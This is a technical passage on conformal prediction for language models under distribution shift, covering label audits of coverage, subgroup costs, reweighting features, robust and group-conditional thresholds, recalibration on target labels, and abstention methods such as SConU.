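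Correcting for only half the shift can leave coverage well below the target. In a separate simulation with a 90% target, coverage was 81.4% without weights, 83.8% with weights for half the shift, and 90.2% with the correct weights. None of these experiments involved text, and they do not show what tolerance would be safe for a language model.

### What unlabelled checks cannot detect

A balance check can reveal a hidden shift when the missing feature appears in the prompt or the model's response. It cannot detect a change in the correct answers, as in the tax allowance example, because the prompts and the model's confidence can both stay the same.

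Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this limit for coverage within each class, that is, among inputs with the same correct answer. They construct two target domains that require different thresholds but can't be told apart using labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. To cover every class in both domains, a method without target labels must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

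### Measuring coverage with target labels

With correct answers to a random sample of target prompts, the user can simply count how many of the answer sets contain them. If the observed coverage is p on n prompts, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the target is 90% and the observed coverage is 86%. With 200 labels, the interval runs from about 81% to 91%, so the true coverage could still be 90%. With 800 labels, it runs from about 84% to 88%, which rules out 90%.

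If observed coverage is 86%, 290 labels are just enough to rule out a true coverage of 90%. Planning for exactly 290 is risky, because if true coverage is 86%, observed coverage will be higher about half the time, and 290 labels will then be too few to rule out 90%. The chance of detecting the shortfall is roughly 37% with 200 labels, 80% with 590 and 90% with 800.

A confidence interval that includes 90% may also include unacceptably low coverage, so it does not show that the threshold works. A user who can accept 88% coverage should check whether the data rule out anything lower. If the observed coverage is exactly 90%, ruling out coverage below 88% at 95% confidence takes about 610 labels.

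Checking whether reweighting improved coverage takes fewer labels than checking whether coverage reaches its target. A higher threshold keeps every answer that a lower one keeps, so the two give different results only on prompts whose correct answer scores between them. Suppose the unweighted threshold covers 78% of 200 labelled prompts and the reweighted one covers 86%. They differ on 16 prompts, and the 95% interval for the difference in coverage is about 4 to 12 percentage points. That is enough to show that the reweighted threshold covers more, but not to show whether it reaches 90%. The same labels can also be used to measure coverage with shuffled weights.

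The sample has to be random, because prompts from user complaints would make coverage look worse than it is. The user should also choose the sample size in advance. Checking after every label and stopping at a convenient result invalidates the ordinary interval, for the same reason as in the balance test. If the user recalibrates on these labels, they need fresh ones to test the new threshold.

### The cost of checking subgroups

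Average coverage can be high even when coverage of some classes is very low. Han and colleagues calibrated a 65-class image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs. A single threshold covered 98.1% of the photographs overall but only 19.2% of those in the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class, still calibrated on clip art, raised coverage of the worst class to 86.4% but roughly doubled the average set size. In another test, of an action-recognition system on a different data set, separate thresholds made almost no difference, and coverage of the worst class stayed near zero.

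For a language model, the natural subgroups are subjects, question types or kinds of user. A group that makes up 5% of prompts contributes only about 40 of 800 random labels. At 86% observed coverage, its 95% interval extends about 11 points on either side. If the operator can recognize the group from the prompt, they can label more prompts from it. Giving each of five groups the precision of the 800-label audit would take 4,000 labels. The operator should also expect false alarms, because among 20 groups with exactly 90% coverage, about one will have a 95% interval that excludes 90% by chance.

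Han and colleagues calculate how many labels it takes to set a reliable threshold for every class at once. With m labels from a class, the most cautious finite threshold is the highest of the m scores. For a 90% target, this is too low if all m scores fall below the class's true 90% quantile, which happens with probability 0.9^m. To keep the risk of any failure across 60 classes below 5%, their method limits each class to a risk of 0.05/120. This requires 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With five groups, the same formula gives 51 labels each.

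These are the minimum numbers for a finite threshold, and the resulting prediction sets can be very large. On an action-recognition task with 60 classes, sets were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149, as those from ordinary per-class thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. The number of labels per class needed to estimate the thresholds to within ε grows in proportion to log(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels needed per class, while adding classes increases it only slowly.

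Checking a rare class takes many labels because the operator does not know which prompts belong to it until someone supplies the correct answers. Finding 74 examples of a class that makes up 1% of prompts takes 7,400 random labels on average. For most services, it is more realistic to check a few groups, chosen in advance, where a missed answer would do the most harm.

### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

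The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the threshold computed from a user's single set can have lower coverage than promised. The coverage of that particular threshold is called training-conditional coverage, although "training" here refers to the calibration questions.

Even with correct weights, the coverage from a given calibration set is often below the target. Pournaderi simulated covariate shifts with known density ratios and 2,000 calibration points. Without any mass at infinity, the weighted quantile's coverage was below its 95% target for 48% to 53% of calibration sets. The results were similar on four real data sets with artificial shifts. Coverage varies around a centre close to the target, so it is too low for about half of the sets. Adding mass at infinity makes shortfalls less common but does not limit them to a chosen rate.

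Pournaderi's remedy is to raise the level of the weighted quantile above 1 − α by a margin large enough that, say, 95% of calibration sets reach the target coverage. In the earlier example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. For a 95% coverage target and 5,000 calibration questions, the formula gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, so the user would take the 96.7% quantile. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about four points. With 500, it exceeds five points, which pushes the level above 100%, and the procedure returns every possible answer.

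On the four real data sets, one version of this method reduced to at most 0.3% the share of calibration sets that fell short. It also widened the prediction intervals by 5% to 78%, depending on the data and the strength of the shift. The margin protects against an unlucky calibration set but not against wrong weights or a hidden shift.

A label audit measures the threshold's coverage, so a shortfall can come from an unlucky calibration sample or from wrong weights or a hidden shift. The effective sample size, n_eff, helps to distinguish these causes. With a 90% target and valid weights, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of roughly √(0.09/n_eff). If n_eff is 45, this is 4.5 percentage points, so an audited coverage of 86% could easily be due to chance. If n_eff is 1,000, it is 0.9 points, and the same result suggests wrong weights or a hidden shift.

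An audit covers the service only at the time of sampling. *WATCH* (2025) proposes monitoring continuously with a statistic that accumulates evidence of unexpected changes while controlling false alarms. The method adapts to mild covariate shifts and, when a shift is harmful, tries to identify whether the answers have changed or the inputs have moved outside the range of the source data. Recognizing changed answers still requires new labels.

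### Symptoms, likely causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Very small effective sample size, or mass at infinity above α | Little overlap, or a classifier that relies on irrelevant text | Test the classifier on held-out prompts, remove standard instructions, then add source questions that resemble the target |
| Many target prompts far from every calibration question | A subject or task missing from the calibration set | Collect labelled questions of that kind |
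| Threshold changes greatly with the embedding model | Noisy weights, or embeddings that register different features | Compare the balance of key features under each embedding |
| Length, question type or confidence remains unbalanced | Weights that are too even, or an embedding that misses the feature | Add the feature to the domain classifier and re-estimate the weights |
| Unlabelled checks pass, but audited coverage is too low | Hidden shift, changed answers or an unlucky calibration set | Recheck old answers, compare the shortfall with the expected spread, and consider recalibrating on target labels |
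| Overall coverage is adequate, but one group falls short | One threshold for groups with different reliability | Label more prompts from that group before changing its threshold |
| Coverage far above the target, with long answer sets | Mass at infinity, or weights driven by harmless differences in style | Compare with the unweighted threshold on the same labels |

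## What to change when text similarity is not enough

If an audit shows that a reweighted threshold misses its target coverage, switching to another sentence embedding may not help, because different embeddings can miss the same hidden shift. The user can instead change the nonconformity score, the features used to compute the weights, the guarantee, the calibration data, or which prompts the model answers. Only labels from the target domain remove the need for assumptions about how the two domains are related.

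### A score from inside the model

A useful score has to be stable across domains and also separate correct answers from wrong ones. If correct answers had the same distribution of scores in both domains, the ordinary threshold would give the right coverage without any weights. But a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each option, would also meet that condition. A threshold of 0.9 would then cover 90% of correct answers in any domain, but the sets would also contain 90% of the wrong options.

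Wang, Kuang and colleagues look for such a score in the model's layers. A language model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Their method applies this final step to every layer ℓ, so each layer has its own probabilities p_ℓ. For a sampled response y with T tokens, it computes

H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_ℓ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x),

which is high if the response is improbable at that layer. It then repeats the calculation without the question, which gives H_ℓ(y | ∅), and adds up the differences over the layers:

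LI(x → y) = Σ_ℓ [H_ℓ(y | ∅) − H_ℓ(y | x)].

This sum is the layer-wise information. If the one-token answer "B" has a probability of 0.1 at some layer without the question and 0.5 with it, that layer contributes log 5, or about 1.6. A stock phrase that is equally likely after any question contributes nothing.

The method samples many responses to each question and rescales their LI values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For each distinct answer a, F_LI(a) is the average rescaled value of the responses that gave it, and F_f(a) is the share of responses that gave it. The nonconformity score is

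s(x, a) = 1 − ½ F_LI(a) − ½ F_f(a).

Suppose 30 of 50 responses choose A, 15 choose B and 5 choose C, with rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The scores are then 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.65 gives the set {A, B}. The rest of the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Sampling limits how low an error rate the operator can promise. If none of the sampled responses to a calibration question is correct, that question's score is infinite. So an operator whose samples miss the correct answer on 15% of questions cannot promise an error rate of 10%.

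The rescaling gives the best-supported answer a value of 1 on easy and hard questions alike, so F_LI can rank the answers to one question but can't show that the whole question is hard. Taken literally, the formula even penalizes unanimity. If all 50 responses are the same letter, their LI values are equal, the rescaled value is 0, and the answer scores 0.5, which is worse than A scored in the example above. These problems do not affect the coverage guarantee, but they can make the sets less useful.

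Wang, Kuang and colleagues tested the layer-wise score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the score with SConU-Pro (described below), which screens out prompts on which the model is unusually uncertain. Averaged over the models, the layer-wise score reduced the error rate from 14.4% to 11.9% and the average set size from 2.17 to 1.80 answers. Both fell for every model.

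The table with these averages does not give the permitted error rate, and an appendix figure plots results at 10%, 20% and 30%. Both methods missed their target if the averages refer to 10%, but were well within it if they refer to 20% or 30%. Some subject pairs can also have much higher error rates than the average. The result is therefore evidence that the score ranks answers better, but not that it restores coverage in a new subject. Wang, Kuang and colleagues claim no formal validity under domain shift.

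The gains were smaller when the subject stayed the same. On medical exam questions at a permitted error rate of 30%, the error rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 23.2% to 22.6%, and its average set shrank from 1.70 to 1.63 answers. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the sets shrank by about 14%, but the error rate rose slightly.

The method needs hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and it has to evaluate each response both with and without the question. Wang, Kuang and colleagues did not compare it with DS-CP. DS-CP accepts any score, so a user with an open model could combine the two.

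### Weights from the model's own behaviour

A user who keeps the original score can replace the sentence embedding with features that track the model's reliability. The model's confidence in its top answer takes the least compute. Agreement among sampled answers requires running the same question several times, but it also works when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Users of open models can also use hidden states.

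Such features can bring the key assumption closer to the truth: among prompts with the same feature z, correct answers have the same score distribution in both domains. When covariate shift holds in the full text and z predicts coverage perfectly, a change in the mix of hidden types does no harm. An imperfect feature also helps, because if coverage varies by at most 10 points among prompts with the same z, the error at that z cannot exceed 10 points, however much the mix changes.

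Suppose the model is confident on 80% of source prompts and unsure on 20%, and the current threshold covers 97.5% of the first group and 60% of the second. Coverage is then 90% in the source, but 79% in a target with equal numbers of each. If the source and target prompts have similar embeddings, weights based on text similarity leave the threshold unchanged. Weights based on confidence are 0.625 for confident prompts and 2.5 for unsure ones. With these weights, coverage on the calibration data at the old threshold is 79%, the same as in the target, so the procedure raises the threshold.

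The correction fails if the same level of confidence corresponds to a different accuracy in the target domain. Suppose the model is often confidently wrong in the new field, so that the old threshold covers only 80% of the prompts on which it is confident. True coverage is then 70%, but coverage on the weighted calibration data is still 79%, so the new threshold is too low. A change in the correct answers has the same effect.

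The choice of feature also matters a great deal. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold itself vary with features of this kind, instead of using them as weights. Their method samples several answers, has a verifier rate each one, and keeps those whose rating passes the threshold for that prompt. On TriviaQA, with a coverage target of 70%, the results were:

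| Threshold depends on | Coverage | Coverage of the worse group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one threshold) | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Spread of the sampled answers | 70.6% | 53.2% | 1.32 |
| Worst verifier rating | 70.7% | 57.4% | 1.26 |
| Grouping based on both | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

The average can be below 1 because some sets are empty. Disagreement among samples, a popular sign of uncertainty, barely helped the worse group when used alone. The last row has an advantage, however, because its own feature defines the two groups in the third column. All the questions came from one data set, so the experiment compares features within a domain and not across a shift.

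A feature can identify hard prompts without giving the system a good way to answer them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varying the threshold raised coverage of roughly the hardest fifth of problems from 80% to 89%, with a 95% target. But this method returned 4.6 answers out of five on average, and returning a single answer to every problem already covered 87% of the worst group.

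### Guarantees for named groups and chosen shifts

The ordinary coverage guarantee is an average over one population, so it no longer holds when the population changes. If coverage is right within each group, it stays right for any mixture of those groups. In the medical example, a user could set separate thresholds for general, recall and dosage questions. Coverage would then not fall if dosage questions became more common, and the user would not need to estimate a density ratio or collect target prompts.

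For groups that do not overlap, this amounts to ordinary conformal prediction within each group. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration questions for a finite threshold and many more for a precise one. Groups that overlap, such as topics and prompt lengths, need a more general method.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) introduces a conformal method for filtering doubtful claims from long answers. The user chooses a list of features Φ(x) of the prompt and response, such as indicators for each group. The threshold is a weighted sum of these features, fitted with the pinball loss that LR-QR also uses. The new prompt's score is unknown, so the method considers possible values for it, refits the threshold with each, and finds the largest value that does not exceed the threshold fitted with it.

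Let C be 1 if the filtered answer meets the user's standard, such as containing no false claims, and 0 otherwise. A slightly randomized version of the method guarantees

E[f(X) (C − (1 − α))] = 0

for every f that is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation states that answers in that group meet the standard at the rate 1 − α. If f is any non-negative function in the family, dividing by its average turns it into a density ratio, and the equation states that the rate is 1 − α in a target with that ratio. A single calibration therefore covers a whole family of covariate shifts, and the user does not have to know which one will occur.

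Cherian and colleagues tested this on 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They grouped people by the number of views of their Wikipedia pages and allowed each filtered biography up to three false claims. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with a person's popularity. The conditional method held the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

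The guarantee is exact only for shifts in the chosen family, and it still requires the correct answers and the model's behaviour to stay the same for a given prompt. The restriction to one family may explain why the group-conditional filter in the CoFact experiments fell well short of its target on biographies. The simulated shifts had an exponential form, which a weighted sum of a few features may not match. On medical answers, the filter exceeded its target but removed most of the claims.

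Cherian and colleagues limit such losses by promising lower accuracy when a prompt is hard. In their medical test, the filter set a promised accuracy for each answer to try to keep at least 70% of its claims. The promised levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual rates well. For one question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% promise would have required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% promise kept almost the whole answer. Users are told the figure and have to decide whether it is good enough.

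### A wider threshold for a bounded shift

In robust conformal prediction, the user sets a limit on how much the distribution of scores may change, and the method finds a threshold that works for every change within that limit. It does not describe how the prompts have changed.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, define the limit with two numbers. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may also move anywhere at all. The worst-case threshold is

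q = Quantile(1 − α + ρ) + ε,

where the quantile refers to the source scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same formula to a finite calibration sample. Conversely, a given threshold q covers at least F(q − ε) − ρ of the correct answers, where F(t) is the share of source scores at or below t.

Suppose the source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02. The ordinary threshold is 0.90, and its coverage could fall to 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83, or 83%. The robust threshold is 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97, which keeps coverage at 90% or more for any shift within the limits set by ρ and ε, apart from sampling error.

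This protects against any cause of the shift, including changed answers and a subject missing from the source. But if ρ is at least α, the shift could move enough scores to make any finite threshold fail, so the sets have to contain every answer. To allow for the 20-point fall in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, ρ would have to be at least 0.2 with ε = 0, which is more than the α of 0.1 for a 90% target.

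The user also has to choose ε and ρ, and cannot estimate them from unlabelled prompts alone. One option is to measure how much the scores changed between several domains that already have labels and assume the next change will be no larger. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on images, so their experiments do not show which values would suit text.

The margin ρ can also supplement reweighting. With a 90% target and 5% of the mass at infinity, DS-CP takes the 94.7% quantile of the weighted calibration scores, which is the robust threshold with ρ = 0.047. If the weights correct part of a shift, ρ only has to cover the rest, including any hidden shift. A user could therefore choose ρ directly instead of having the largest calibration weight determine it.

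The robust guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds a further margin to the threshold so that the guarantee holds with a chosen probability for the particular calibration set used.

### Labels from the target domain

If the user has correct answers to a random sample of target prompts, they can calibrate ordinary conformal prediction on that sample instead of the source questions. This corrects for every kind of shift, including shifts that don't show in the text, and needs no embeddings or weights. It remains valid as long as later prompts come from the same population and the model and the correct answers stay the same.

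The drawback is that a threshold based on few labels is imprecise. At a 90% target, its true coverage has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 labels and about 3 points with 99.

Adding the old questions at a low weight makes the threshold more precise but may bias it. Suppose a user has 100 target labels with a weight of 1 and 500 source labels with a weight of 0.05, all fixed in advance. The effective sample size rises from 100 to 154, which reduces the standard deviation from 3 points to about 2.4. The source questions carry 20% of the total weight. If the two score distributions are 0.2 apart in total variation, coverage can fall short by up to 2 × 0.20 × 0.2, or 8 points, under the bound of Barber and colleagues. With equal weights, the source questions would carry 83% and the bound would rise to 33 points. The old questions are worth including only if the user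 has reason to think the domains are close.

*BUDDY*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, combines source and target data at an earlier stage, when correcting the model's probabilities. It needs a large source set and a small target set for the same task, and the two sets must overlap to some extent. It first trains an ensemble of calibrators on the source set, then applies temperature scaling within groups. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that makes probabilities more or less extreme. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. Finally, BUDDY adapts the result to the target by giving more weight to examples that a classifier rates as target-like.

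*BUDDY* improved calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions with few target examples. Its guarantee covers calibration error within groups, which is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but not whether a set of answers contains the correct one. A user who wants both could compute the nonconformity score from the corrected probabilities, then set the threshold using target labels that *BUDDY* did not use. Reusing the same labels would break the requirement that the score function be fixed before calibration. With only 100 target labels, the user has to decide how to divide them between improving the score and making the threshold more precise.

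### Declining to answer

A system can also leave out the prompts for which its calibration data are a poor guide. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, screen prompts by the model's uncertainty, which they measure as the entropy of its predictions. For a new prompt with uncertainty u_new and N calibration questions with uncertainties u_i, the method computes

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with u_i ≥ u_new) / (N + 1)

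and declines to answer if p is below a chosen level δ. With 99 calibration questions, of which two are at least as uncertain as the new prompt, p is 0.03, so the system declines at δ = 0.05. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only those calibration questions whose own answer sets would have contained the correct answer. If that is true of just one of the two, p falls to 0.02.

This test uses the model's confidence, not text similarity. A prompt on an unfamiliar subject passes if the model is confident, and one on a familiar subject fails if the model is unusually unsure. The test therefore catches shifts towards questions on which the model is unsure, but not shifts towards questions it answers confidently but wrongly.

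Wang, Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, with a permitted error rate of 28%. Without screening, the answer sets missed the correct answer to 83% of mathematics questions. Screening with SConU reduced the error rate to 15%.

This improvement depends on how many questions the system still answered. Out of 100 mathematics questions, the unscreened sets succeeded on 17. If screening changed only which questions the system answered, and not the sets themselves, it could keep at most those 17 successes. With an error rate of 15%, the system then answered at most 20 questions and declined at least 80. Declining that many may be right for a model that does poorly on these questions, but it does not make the model useful for mathematics.

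SConU-Pro was even more selective. When the calibration questions came from psychology or biology, each prediction set for the questions it kept contained exactly one answer, and for most subjects that answer was always correct. An error rate so far below the permitted 28% suggests that it kept mainly easy questions.

Passing the test shows only that the model's uncertainty is not unusually high, so the prompt may still not be exchangeable with the calibration questions. For example, mathematics and psychology questions with the same entropy could differ in reliability. The guarantee therefore needs a further assumption to hold for the prompts that pass, and it does not apply to those the system declined.

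Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, return a single answer or none at all. They compute an uncertainty value for each response and set a cut-off from calibration questions so that the system answers a chosen share a of prompts. Suppose the model answered c of n calibration questions correctly, and at least a share r of correct responses pass the cut-off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response is correct, given that the system answers, is at least

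[r / (a + 1/(n + 1))] × (c/n).

If the model is right on 60% of 999 calibration questions, the system answers half of all prompts, and 75% of correct responses pass, the bound is about 90%. The formula uses accuracy on the calibration set in place of the model's true accuracy, so a small calibration set needs a margin for sampling error.

The uncertainty value combines the model's probabilities with three geometric measurements inside the network. The first is how much the blocks thought to store factual knowledge contribute to each token's hidden state. The second is how far those blocks rotate the hidden state, since rotation, unlike a change of length, can change which token comes next. The third is how closely the hidden state aligns with typical states from correct and incorrect responses. On six data sets, an average of 75% of the method's answers were correct, excluding questions on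 which it abstained.

For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, the new value separated correct from incorrect responses better than the model's probabilities alone. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.60 for the probabilities. Part of this advantage may come from the method's training on labelled examples from each data set, which the plain probabilities did not use.

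Xu and colleagues split each data set internally and did not test a change of domain. Both of their guarantees assume exchangeability, so they cover only answered prompts from the source population. In a new domain, the operator can observe how often the system answers. If the cut-off was set so that the system would answer 80% of prompts and it answers only 40%, something relevant has changed. A steady rate is less informative, because the model may be just as confident but wrong more often. With labels from the new domain, the operator can recalibrate the cut-off, and the guarantee then covers answered prompts in that domain.

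### Choosing between the alternatives

The choice depends on access to the model and to target labels. A user of a closed model without target labels can still weight calibration data by confidence or agreement, set separate thresholds for groups, add a robust margin or decline uncertain prompts. With even a modest number of target labels, recalibration is the first option to consider, because it is the only one that also corrects for unknown changes in the answers, however large.

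| Change | What it needs besides labelled source questions | What it guarantees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise score | Hidden states and repeated sampling | Source coverage only | Scores of correct answers change in the target |
| Weights from confidence, agreement or hidden states | Unlabelled target prompts and model outputs | Target coverage if the density ratio is known and the feature captures the shift | The model is confidently wrong in the new domain |
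| Group-conditional threshold | Recognizable groups, with enough labels in each | Coverage in each group and under shifts in the chosen family | Reliability changes within a group |
| Robust threshold | Limits ε and ρ on the change in scores | Coverage for any shift within the limits | The limits are too small, or so large that the sets contain every answer |
| Recalibration on the target | A random sample of target labels | Target coverage, on average over calibration sets | Few labels, or a further shift |
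| *BUDDY* | A small labelled target set that overlaps with the source | A bound on calibration error within groups, not coverage | Little overlap, or too few labels left to set a threshold |
| Screening with SConU | A measure of the model's uncertainty | Coverage for the prompts it keeps, if they are exchangeable with the calibration data | Confident errors pass, or the system declines most prompts |
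| Geometry-based abstention | Hidden states and labels to train the uncertainty value | A minimum accuracy on answered prompts from the calibration population | The value is less informative in the target |
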